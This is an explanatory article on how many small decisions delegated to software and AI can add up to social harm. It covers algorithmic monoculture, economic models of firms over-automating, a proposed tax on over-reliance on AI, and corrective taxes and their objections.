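# Incentive design to keep small automated decisions from causing large social harm

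## How small delegated decisions add up

The tyranny of small decisions is a situation in which many minor choices, each sensible for the person making it, add up to an outcome that the same people would have rejected if offered it as a single choice. The phrase comes from the American economist Alfred Kahn's essay *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), which discussed shoppers and travellers. Firms, public agencies and private individuals now delegate many such choices to software and AI systems. This raises the question of whether those choices could together cause harm that nobody intended, and whether taxes, fees, liability or other rule changes could prevent it.

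Kahn's example was the passenger railway of Ithaca, New York. Its trains ran in all weather but were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus on good days and fell back on the train when conditions were bad. *A Closed Road* (Futility Closet, 2016) recounts that the railway shut down the line in May 1959 because ticket sales could not sustain it. Commuters expressed dismay, but each had chosen reasonably, since buying one more ticket would not have saved the line. The railway company had to make a single, nearly all-or-nothing decision about the service, and it based that decision on total ticket sales.

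To test whether something had gone wrong, Kahn proposed that each resident ask himself what he would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains available. If that sum exceeded what he actually spent on fares, the market had understated the railway's value to him. Kahn believed that it had, but his evidence was his own answer to the question. Even a full survey of Ithaca would not have shown that the closure was a mistake unless the pledges also covered the cost of running the trains.

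The travellers hurt themselves as well as each other, because their choices use up an option that each of them assumed would remain. The Living Economics website's summary of the essay treats this as the most important point and describes how the decline feeds itself. As passengers leave for cars and planes, the railway can no longer attract the capital and managers it needs to improve, so the trains get worse and leaving becomes even more reasonable. The ecologist William Odum described a similar pattern in 1982. Almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, without anyone deciding to destroy the marshes.

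### Delegation and its cost to others

Delegation means letting a system make a decision, or the recommendation that in practice settles it, in place of a person. A loan officer who signs whatever the system recommends has delegated the decision, even though she still signs it. An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decider. An incentive instrument is a rule that changes what a decision costs or earns the decider, such as a tax, fee, quota, liability rule or bonus.

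In a hypothetical case, a delegation saves its user 1 euro and costs 1,000 other people 0.2 cents each. The others lose 2 euros in total, so society loses 1 euro on each delegation. No one complains, because none of the 1,000 would notice the loss, and even for someone who did, a minute spent complaining would be worth more than the money it could recover. If users make ten million such delegations a day, they save 10 million euros and other people lose 20 million, leaving society 10 million euros poorer each day.

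The users and the victims can be the same people. Suppose a society has ten million members and each makes one such delegation a day. Each member gains 1 euro from their own delegation and loses 2 euros to the thousand delegations by others that affect them. Everyone would be better off if the tool did not exist, but nobody gains by giving it up alone, because a person who stops using it gives up the 1 euro and still loses the 2 euros. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do so.

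Small individual harms can add up to more or less than a delegation saves. If the same delegation cost each of the 1,000 people 0.05 cents, the total harm would be 50 cents against a saving of 1 euro, and society should want as many of these delegations as people care to make. A ban on small external harms would therefore lose a good deal of value. A corrective tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others, would preserve the worthwhile delegations. At a harm of 0.2 cents per person, the tax would be 2 euros per delegation, so a user who saves 1 euro would stop, while a user who saves 5 euros would pay and continue. The example assumes the harm per person is known, but a real tax authority would have to find it out.

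Kahn's loop can occur here too. A bank's customers might use a chatbot for easy questions because it is quicker, and phone the bank's staff only about difficult cases. If the bank then closed the phone line because calls had fallen, customers with difficult cases would have no staff to call, even though each use of the chatbot was a good choice at the time. A tax on harm to others would only partly address this, because part of the loss falls on the people who made the choices.

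### Four ways in which automation magnifies the problem

Collective decisions can have this flaw without computers, but automation can make it worse in four ways: the harm from a decision falls on people other than the decider, many deciders use the same tool, systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, and responsibility is spread so widely that nobody holds it.

Decisions harmed bystanders long before software, but a person who decides by hand often sees some of the consequences, if only because she has to read the letters she turns down. The buyer of an automated system chooses what it optimises, usually something on the buyer's own accounts such as handling time or revenue, and has little reason to pay for measuring the effects on strangers. Each decision may do no more harm than before, but automation has removed the one person who might have noticed it.

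A shared tool concentrates errors on the same people, even when it makes no more errors overall. Suppose that each of three lenders wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, a sound applicant who tries all three has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused every time. If all three run the same tool on the same data, the chance is 1 in 20. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender has a reason to act, and the applicants the tool ranks lowest are refused everywhere. Researchers call reliance on one algorithm, or near-copies of it, algorithmic monoculture.

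Many financial firms use AI models from the same suppliers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators, for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the firms, 76 per cent used models from OpenAI and 57 per cent used models from Google, so many must use both. The survey also found that 63 per cent ran internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies train and others build on. Sharing a supplier does not necessarily mean making the same mistakes, because two banks can put the same model to different uses, with different data and instructions, and err on different customers.

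Speed matters when one system's output becomes another's input. In another invented example, two sellers use programs to set prices automatically. One keeps its price 10 per cent above its rival's because it has the better reputation, and the other keeps its price 2 per cent below. Neither rule is absurd, but together they raise the price by 7.8 per cent every round, so after fifty rounds it is more than forty times its starting level. Someone would notice within a week if each round took a day, but at one second per round, all fifty would finish before anyone saw the price. Something similar happened on a large scale in the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

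People can also fall behind because there is too much to review. In the Cambridge survey, software engineering was the most mature use of AI in finance, and according to the report, the amount and speed of AI-written code make traditional manual review increasingly ineffective. This is an assessment, not a measured failure rate, but it is plausible because the hours available for review do not grow with the amount of code.

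Responsibility for a delegated decision is spread across many parties. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a firm buys the product and sets its thresholds, and an employee clicks to approve. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be responsible for such systems, respondents disagreed. Regulators most often named the regulated financial firm (38 per cent), but only 18 per cent of the firms themselves and 16 per cent of AI vendors did. Both groups most often preferred to decide case by case. Small companies may not have considered the question at all. According to a Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), about 74 per cent of owners who use AI have no formal policy on how employees may use it. The respondents were 2,473 graduates of Goldman Sachs' own training programme,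 so the figure does not describe small firms in general.

### What AI adds to the old problem

The effort of acting used to discourage people, unintentionally, from acting when they had little to gain. If writing an objection to a planning decision takes an hour, a resident with 20 cents at stake will not write one. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little human input at each step, can draft and file the objection in moments, which makes it worth filing even for 20 cents. An official still needs a quarter of an hour to read each one. The old effort was wasteful and fell hardest on people with little time, but it prevented many actions that would have brought a tiny private benefit and placed a significant burden on others. As the effort per decision approaches zero, these actions become common.

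The cost of running a model is near zero for a single short decision, but not for long chains of work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that about one respondent in five said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Providers commonly bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and one McKinsey author remarks that the price per token has fallen while the number of tokens consumed has risen faster. These costs still limit use somewhat, but they are a poor substitute for a corrective tax because the bill reflects the computing a decision takes and is unrelated to the harm it does to third parties.

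Delegating decisions to copies of one model also makes the decisions more alike. Clerks who apply the same rule apply it slightly differently, so an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another. That second chance is less likely with copies of a model, which tend to agree when given the same file and instructions.

### How far organisations delegate

Published adoption figures range from about a fifth to more than two thirds, mostly because the surveys count different things. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about AI agents, which they defined as systems based on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Of respondents at organisations with more than 1 billion dollars in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At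 smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 participants in 97 countries, whose answers McKinsey weighted by each country's share of world output. The results are based on what people reported about their employers, and a company that is scaling agents in one function may not use them in others.

The US government's figure is lower and rests on a far larger sample. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026. The share has since risen. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Bureau's data, gives 24.6 per cent for the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0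 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that between those dates, following an executive order, the Bureau reworded its question to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable. Most US employers are small, which pulls the average down. In Willison's chart of the Bureau's data, firms with 250 or more employees averaged 40.7 per cent over the six surveys to early October.

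Using AI is also very different from delegating to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66 per cent of the firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks, and that 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions. Some of that augmentation will in effect be delegation, because employees pass on the system's suggestions without checking them, but adoption surveys cannot measure how often this happens.

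In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 per cent of financial firms reported that they were at least piloting AI agents, with 29 per cent running pilots and 23 per cent further along. Participation was voluntary and the firms rated themselves. Firms keen on AI were probably more willing to answer, as the Centre acknowledges in its report.

A high adoption rate can go with very light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Large-scale delegation is therefore well under way in some big companies and still marginal in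 most small ones. All of these surveys count organisations or people, so the number of decisions delegated is unknown. One insurer with an automated claims desk may delegate more decisions in a day than ten thousand shops that use a chatbot for advertising copy.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether small delegated decisions add up to harm and what incentives could do about it. Economists can use a formal model to prove that firms will automate too much under certain assumptions, and to calculate the tax that would correct this. The proof doesn't show whether real firms meet those assumptions. Philosophers and lawyers use conceptual arguments to establish that a type of harm is possible, or that existing legal categories miss it, without claiming to know how common it is.

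Experiments provide the best evidence about causes. When researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a system, or pay some of them for careful checking, they can attribute the difference in behaviour to the assignment. These experiments are artificial, though, because participants usually face short tasks and small stakes. Experiments with groups of AI agents are easy to repeat, and researchers can change a single rule and observe the effect on prices or a shared resource over many rounds. The results may hold only for the models and instructions used, and models quickly become outdated.

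Studies of systems in use can document actual harm to applicants, patients and tenants, but investigators often lack a comparable group that was not subject to the system, and the companies that run the systems tend to hold the data. The most direct evidence on incentives comes from cases where an authority or a market changed the price of an automated action and someone measured behaviour before and after. Even then, other things may have changed at the same time, and a fee that works on a stock exchange might fail in hiring. Laws and supervisors' reports show which harms an authority recognises and has the power to act on. Surveys, including those behind the adoption figures above, record what people believe or are willing to report.

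## Models in which every firm automates too much

A worker who loses her job to software spends less, and much of that lost spending would have gone to firms other than the one that dismissed her. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a formal model of this externality in *The AI Layoff Trap* and conclude that competing firms will automate more than is good for the firms themselves, even when every manager can foresee this outcome.

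The model has N identical firms in one sector. Each has the same number of tasks and chooses what share of them to move from people to AI. A person costs the wage w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate into the business. A parameter k sets how steeply this integration cost rises. A firm that has automated half its tasks pays k/2 to integrate the next one, and the last task costs k to integrate.

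Sales depend on wages because workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's product. Workers who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay through new work or benefits, so each automated task reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. All firms sell at the same price and share total spending equally, so the firm that automated the task loses ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

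Suppose there are five firms, a task costs 100 euros in wages or 30 euros in AI, workers spend half their income in the sector, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, and k is 100 euros. Automating a task then saves a firm 70 euros and reduces the sector's sales by 35 euros, but the firm itself loses only 7 euros of those sales. It therefore automates until integrating the next task would cost 63 euros, which happens at 63 per cent of its tasks. If the five firms decided together, they would count all 35 euros and stop at 35 per cent.

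Each firm chooses an automation rate of (s − ℓ/N)/k, the joint optimum is (s − ℓ)/k, and the gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both rates lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose illustrative ratios for wages, AI costs and spending rather than estimating them from data.

### Why foresight does not stop the race

Knowing all this does not change an individual firm's best choice. When its rivals automate, its sales fall by the same amount whether or not it automates too, so automating 63 per cent of its tasks is most profitable whatever they do. Economists call this a dominant strategy. If all five firms stop at 35 per cent, each earns about 6.10 euros more per task, averaged over all its tasks, than if none had automated. A firm that goes to 63 per cent while the others stay at 35 gains 10 euros over the same baseline. If all five go to 63 per cent, each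 gains only 2.20 euros, and a firm that stays at 35 per cent while the others go to 63 loses 1.70 euros.

Workers' total income, including the income that displaced workers recover, also falls further, to 56 per cent of its original level instead of 76 per cent.

More competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. The gap is zero for a monopolist and 17.5 percentage points with two firms. With very many firms, each ignores nearly all of the damage and automates 70 per cent of its tasks, twice the joint optimum, and the example's entire gain in profit disappears.

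More productive AI widens the gap between the equilibrium automation rate and the joint optimum, but cheaper AI does not. If AI costs, say, 10 euros per task instead of 30, each firm automates 83 per cent and the joint optimum rises to 55 per cent, so the gap is still 28 points. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates can also take sales from its rivals. All the firms try this and their gains cancel out, but the equilibrium rate rises while the joint optimum stays the same.

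In the most alarming version of the model, firms replace all their workers and all end up poorer than if none had automated. This happens when integration costs nothing and AI is weak enough that the saving per task is smaller than the demand lost. With the spending figures above, AI would have to cost more than 65 euros for a task that costs 100 euros in wages. If AI cost 30 euros and integration cost nothing, full automation would be in the firms' joint interest.

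### Which policies reach the decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against the gap. The table applies their formulas to the five-firm example.

| Policy | Each firm automates | Joint optimum | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Basic income, any amount | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Tax on profits, any rate below 100% | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Workers receive all profits | 58% | 35% | 23 |
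| Retraining doubles recovered pay to 60% | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Four of the five firms agree to hold back | 42% (members) | 35% | 7 |
| Tax of 28 euros per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income goes to employed and displaced workers alike, so it raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount and doesn't change the incentive to automate the next task. It may even do some harm, because higher profits attract new firms and the gap is wider in a sector with more firms. Payments aimed at displaced workers, such as wage insurance, raise η and so reduce the demand lost with each layoff. A tax on profits takes the same fraction at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same.

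Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, since they spend part of it in the sector, but no firm would do this voluntarily. In the example, a firm that gives its workers one euro gets 10 cents back in sales.

Retraining narrows the gap even as it increases automation, because automation does less damage when people find other work. Under a pact among four firms, each member would gain 4.40 euros per task and the firm outside it 8.10, which weakens the incentive to join. Firms also cannot easily verify how much their rivals have automated, and because much of the investment is irreversible, punishing a firm that broke the pact would come too late. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff does not address most of the damage, which falls on the owners of rival firms.

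The abstract of *The AI Layoff Trap* claims that only a corrective tax can eliminate the gap, but in the paper's model the gap also closes if displaced workers recover their full pay or if every firm joins a binding agreement. The authors think both are unlikely. For their doubt about pay, they cite research on earlier layoffs that found large and lasting losses of earnings.

The tax works because it charges each firm for the part of the lost demand that it pushes onto others, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.28w per task in the example. If the government returns the revenue to the firms as a lump sum, they earn the full cooperative profit. If it keeps the revenue, they are 3.70 euros per task worse off than if nobody had automated, and so worse off than in the untaxed race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers, partly through retraining, which would lower the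 tax needed later. Firms would then have good reason to oppose the tax, even though it corrects their collective mistake.

### What the result depends on

The 35 per cent rate in the example maximises the firms' combined profits, so a cartel would choose it too. Competing firms ordinarily earn less than a cartel, and economists usually welcome this because buyers pay less. Prices also fall in the basic model. A firm produces the same quantity with AI as with people, so when spending drops, the price drops until everything sells, and anyone whose income comes from outside the sector gets more for their money.

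Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in money, which leaves out the benefit of cheaper output to buyers. They acknowledge this omission when they discuss more productive AI. Their model therefore shows only that the sector's firms and workers both lose income. Whether society as a whole loses depends on how much other buyers gain.

Two further assumptions are hard to justify together. The lost demand is large only if workers spend much of their income on the products of the sector that employs them. The example's figure of half is far too high for call-centre staff, who buy very little from call centres. At 2 per cent, each automated task in the example would remove 1.40 euros of sales instead of 35, and the gap would be about one point. A high figure makes more sense if the "sector" is something like the whole consumer economy, and the authors argue that looking at a single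 sector understates the problem, since layoffs anywhere reduce spending everywhere. But they also assume that owners spend none of their profits in the sector, which is plausible for one industry but hard to believe of an entire economy.

In an extension where owners spend half their profits in the sector, the equilibrium automation rate in the example falls from 63 to 58 per cent. Most of the gap remains because the model still doesn't count what firms pay for AI and its integration as anyone's income. If the suppliers who receive that money also spent half of it in the sector, automation would no longer reduce total demand. The trap therefore depends on enough money not being spent in the sector, for example because owners hoard profits or payments go abroad.

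Later models handle the leak differently. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of automation in a local economy, finds that spending by owners changes the size of the demand feedback but does not necessarily remove it. Fast re-employment can remove it if the new jobs are in the same local market, because workers who move away spend their wages elsewhere. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), household savings can finance productive capital, so unspent profits can return to production, a channel that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out.

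Falling wages only partly correct the problem. As layoffs push wages down, replacing workers with AI saves less, so firms automate less. If the wage in the example fell from 100 to 80 euros, the gap at that wage would shrink from 28 points to about 22. Automation would stop altogether if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, but the people who kept their jobs would then earn little more than that cost. Free entry of new firms doesn't help, since each firm still bears only a fraction of the loss. The paper argues, without a formal proof, that the gap would also survive other forms of price competition, and it leaves differences between firms to future work.

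How quickly displaced workers find comparable jobs matters more than any of this. If they moved into better-paid work, automation would add to demand, but each firm would capture only a fraction of that benefit, so firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. The blog post *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand* raises this possibility as an objection to the paper, along with its assumptions of a single closed sector and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas had already covered the case of better-paid work, which they consider unlikely given past experience. Another version of their abstract, which the newsletter Unpopular Front quotes, sets the model in "a transitioning economy". It is safer to read the model as describing a transition, because over a long enough period people retrain and new occupations appear.

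So far there is little sign of displacement on the scale the model needs. The paper opens with layoffs, including the payments company Block's decision in February 2026 to cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, which its chief executive attributed to AI. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which reasoned that output per remaining worker should be accelerating if AI were replacing people at scale, and found that it generally was not. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, discusses payroll data on customer-service staff and software developers. It finds the timing of the apparent AI effect "somewhat surprising", since AI models could do little in 2022, and suggests rising interest rates and pandemic over-hiring as other possible causes. Productivity gains often lag behind a new technology, so this evidence does not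 rule out the trap occurring later.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more specific test, whether profits shrink during mass layoffs, and say that they identify a structural vulnerability, not an active crisis. Raw Story's *Economist flags 'hard proof' of imminent economic collapse* reported that the economist Chris Blattman had called the paper "hard proof" of a coming disaster, but the model's parameters are illustrative, so it cannot prove that one is coming.

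Other critics dispute the wider story of collapsing demand, especially a widely read scenario set in 2028 that the paper cites. They disagree about how many economists believe it. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* claims that basically no economists fall for such arguments, while the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, writing in GeekWire, attributes the argument to "many economists". Etzioni cites a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities that businesses may adopt AI much more slowly than AI improves. In the Layoff Trap this would mean a high k. Doubling k in the example halves both rates and cuts the gap to 14 points, so slow adoption reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

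### A second model, in which skills wear away

People who decide to automate can shift the harm from lost spending onto others, and they may be able to do the same with lost skill. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary paper, models individuals instead of firms. In the model, each person has a stock of unaided skill and a stock of "cognitive debt", meaning work done with AI that the person could not reproduce, check or correct alone. Handing more thinking to AI raises output today, but it reduces learning from doing the work and adds to a debt that compounds. Practising without AI rebuilds skill and reduces the debt.

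The debt does no harm in ordinary times, but when the AI fails or a task lies beyond its abilities, output drops in proportion to the debt. Even people who weigh their own future sensibly take on some debt, because part of the harm comes later and part falls on others.

Calm periods make this worse. People in the model judge the danger by how often crises have occurred, so every quiet year lowers their estimate and they rely on AI more. Meanwhile, the ratio of debt to skill rises across society, and so does the true chance of a crisis. After a failure, people with output targets may use more AI to fix the AI's mistakes. The result depends on this naive way of learning about risk, and Meng concedes that people who understood the process would not necessarily relax in quiet times. It also requires that declining AI quality, which the model includes, does not discourage users faster than quiet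 years reassure them.

Meng's corrective tax on handing thinking to AI has three parts. The first charges for systemic risk, because each person's reliance slightly raises the chance of a crisis that affects everyone. The second charges for the loss of shared skills, because a population that can still check AI output protects even those who never check it. The third charges for an arms race, in which heavier AI use by some raises the standard employers apply to everyone. The tax should be higher when a few AI suppliers dominate the market, and it should rise during calm periods, much as bank regulators require larger capital buffers in good years.

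The arms-race part is the least well supported. Meng observes that when everyone behaves alike, nobody falls below the average, so nobody incurs the penalty for doing so, and individuals choose as if it did not exist. The planner's objective also omits the penalty, so it is hard to see where the extra charge comes from. The appendix derives two of the three parts in a different form from the main text. Meng estimates none of the quantities, so the model can be used to suggest what a tax should respond to but not to calculate a rate.

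Some proposed measures, such as professional exams taken without AI and stress tests for work that depends on it, do not need a rate. Employers who would rather pay people to check AI output may find it expensive. Research cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggests that motivating human overseers costs more as AI becomes more reliable.

### Objections to taxing automation

Both taxes require an authority to measure something that firms and individuals do in private. Meng's tax is harder to administer because it should fall on AI use that replaces thinking and exempt use that teaches. The proposed criterion is whether the use leaves a person better able to do the task unaided, which can differ between two students who have similar conversations with the same chatbot.

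Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that setting the rate of the Layoff Trap tax requires only sector-level figures on wages, spending and re-employment. They add that even an imprecise tax would do some good. In the example, a tax at half the right rate recovers three quarters of the lost profit if the revenue goes back to the firms, but a tax at twice the right rate leaves them no better off than no tax. If displaced workers recover all their pay, the 28-euro tax reduces profit by exactly as much as the automation race it was supposed to prevent. An error in η therefore matters more than an error in counting automated tasks.

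Collecting the tax still requires counting the automated tasks. The paper suggests mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. Payroll records show that people left, but not that software took over their tasks. They would also miss a new company that never hired anyone, so a tax that relied on them alone would favour such companies over competitors that already have staff. A stock exchange can charge a fee on automated orders because every order passes through its systems, but no tax office has a comparable view of the tasks inside a firm.

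Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, show that even defining "AI" in a tax code is difficult. They ask whether the electricity used to produce search engine results counts as AI-related, since the searches generate data that developers use to train models. The tax code must also specify whether the developer, the company deploying the system or the data centre's owner should pay.

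Lawmakers can avoid some of this by taxing something that is already metered. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's legislature approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. Electricity use is a sensible tax base if the harm is pressure on the grid, but a poor one for lost jobs or skills, because a model that replaces a clerk may use less power than one that makes videos for entertainment.

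Firms would also try to avoid a tax. They could relabel AI as ordinary software, buy the finished service from a supplier abroad or move the computing to a place with lower rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas admit that a country acting alone could drive adoption offshore, and they suggest international coordination or border adjustments like those in carbon policy. This objection is stronger against a tax on AI services, which cross borders easily, than against a tax on electricity used by an existing data centre.

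Another worry is that a firm that pays for a harm will treat the payment as permission to cause it. This is hardly an objection when the harm is lost demand, since a corrective tax is meant to let worthwhile automation go ahead. The objection is serious when no payment would make the harm acceptable. Faivre and Cen consider privacy loss and discrimination poor candidates for taxation for a similar reason.

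Faivre and Cen nevertheless favour taxing AI for some purposes, and their practical case is reasonable. Firms already file tax returns and tax offices already audit them, while many proposed AI rules depend on inspectors and measurement tools that do not yet exist. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority. They also mention an evaluation of South Korea's so-called robot tax, which operated through a tax credit for investment in automation. The evaluation found the policy potentially cost-effective for creating jobs. A credit for machinery is much easier to administer than a charge per automated task, because firms claim it themselves and must document what they bought.

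### Putting the decisions in one place

*The Layoff Trap* contains a remedy that needs no tax, which is for a single firm to own the whole sector. That firm would bear the full loss of demand caused by its automation, so in the example it would choose to stop at 35 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argue that AI will make decisions more centralised anyway. They study when a headquarters uses information better than local managers do, so their results bear on whether such a firm could work, but they do not address whether it would treat outsiders well.

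The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this argument with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and its branches. Ownership affects how much effort each party puts into things that no contract can specify. Central ownership produces more when the gain from coordination is large enough. It is sufficient for joint direction to multiply the return on a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the share of that return a manager could achieve alone. With α at 0.2, this threshold is 1.6, though central ownership can also produce more below it. But if managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, local ownership always does better.

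AI weakens that last obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and by letting the headquarters process more of that data. In a chain of ten branches with the same α, the formula favours a centre that can handle only five branches at once when its multiplier reaches about 2.5. That threshold falls to about 1.25 if the centre can handle all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collect historical examples that fit this pattern. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. In US retailing, the combined share of the four largest firms rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of this happened before current AI, and other causes contributed, so it is better evidence about information technology in general than about current AI. Some decisions will probably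 still stay local because they involve rare cases with little data, need a response in milliseconds, or fall under laws that require a human professional.

A central decision-maker counts only the harm that affects its own finances. The monopolist in the five-firm example stops at 35 per cent because its profits peak there. A planner who gave workers' income one fifth of the weight and profits the rest would stop at 17.5 per cent, by the Layoff Trap's formula, and one who gave workers' income a third would allow no automation at all. The model also understates the harm of monopoly because it fixes output, so the single owner cannot sell less and charge more, as monopolists usually do.

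Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe political harms. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and those that control search and summaries influence what the public reads. People with fewer decisions to make have less reason to invest in their own skills, which over time could weaken civic life as well as the economy. This lower investment would worsen the loss of shared skills that Meng wants to tax. In Meng's model, a crisis also becomes more likely as the market for AI systems becomes more concentrated, because people who depend on the same few systems tend to fail together.

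## Models in which everyone relies on the same tool

Firms that depend on the same AI system can all fail together in a crisis, as in Meng's model, but a shared tool can also do harm without a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two employers adopt the same ranking of applicants because it is more accurate than their own, and both can end up with weaker hires than if the shared ranking had never existed.

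### How a better ranking can leave both firms worse off

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. An applicant is worth the same to either firm, but neither can observe that value. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that a vendor sells to both. The recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer, but it gives both firms the same list. After the firms choose how to rank applicants, one firm, picked at random, hires first. That firm takes the top person on its list, and the other takes the highest-ranked person on its own list who is still available.

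Suppose there are three applicants, worth 100, 50 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. For a recruiter, each wrong pair halves the probability, so a recruiter ranks the best applicant first 57 per cent of the time. The algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

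| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.07 | 61.40 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.95 | 61.86 |

Using the algorithm is a dominant strategy, since a firm does better with it whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and average 61.86, although they would average 62.07 if both kept their recruiters. With a shared algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the same list, so one mistake can affect both hires. A recruiter would instead give that firm a fresh assessment of the remaining applicants. The best applicant goes unhired 12.6 per cent of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6 per cent with recruiters.

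Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because an independent opinion is more useful than a repeated one. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. At that point, two firms that share the algorithm each do as well as a firm that uses a recruiter while its rival uses the algorithm. But that firm would do better if its rival also used a recruiter, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for it to hire. Both firms would therefore gain by going back to recruiters. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, it becomes strictly the better choice for each firm, even though both would still do better with recruiters.

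The proof requires that an independent second opinion be worth having and that a less accurate rival leave better applicants to choose from. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model of rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with fifteen applicants in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent one.

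The losses in their examples are small. The loss is about 4 per cent in one case with three applicants, and in a case with three firms the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. In the example above, the loss is about a third of 1 per cent, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best applicant first between roughly 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, at least one firm has reason to keep its recruiter, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. The proportional loss can be much larger when some applicants would cost a firm more than they produce, because an overall gain can then turn into an overall loss.

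### Who misses out

Applicants may worry less about the average quality of hires than about every firm refusing them. In the earlier example, three lenders each wrongly refused 5 per cent of sound applicants. With ten such lenders, the chance that all of them refuse the same sound applicant is about 1 in 10 trillion if their errors are independent, but still 1 in 20 if they share one tool. Independent errors spread the wrong refusals over 40 per cent of sound applicants, nearly all of whom can borrow from another lender. A shared tool concentrates the same number of refusals on 5 per cent of sound applicants, leaving them unable to borrow from any of the ten. Real tools fall between these extremes, and researchers have measured how often deployed models fail on the same people.

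Raghavan has since co-written a defence of shared tools, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that arithmetic of this kind lets the number of successful applicants vary. If ten employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, the same number of applicants will miss out whether or not the employers share a tool. Once one employer has hired someone, an applicant it passed over may also be next on another employer's list.

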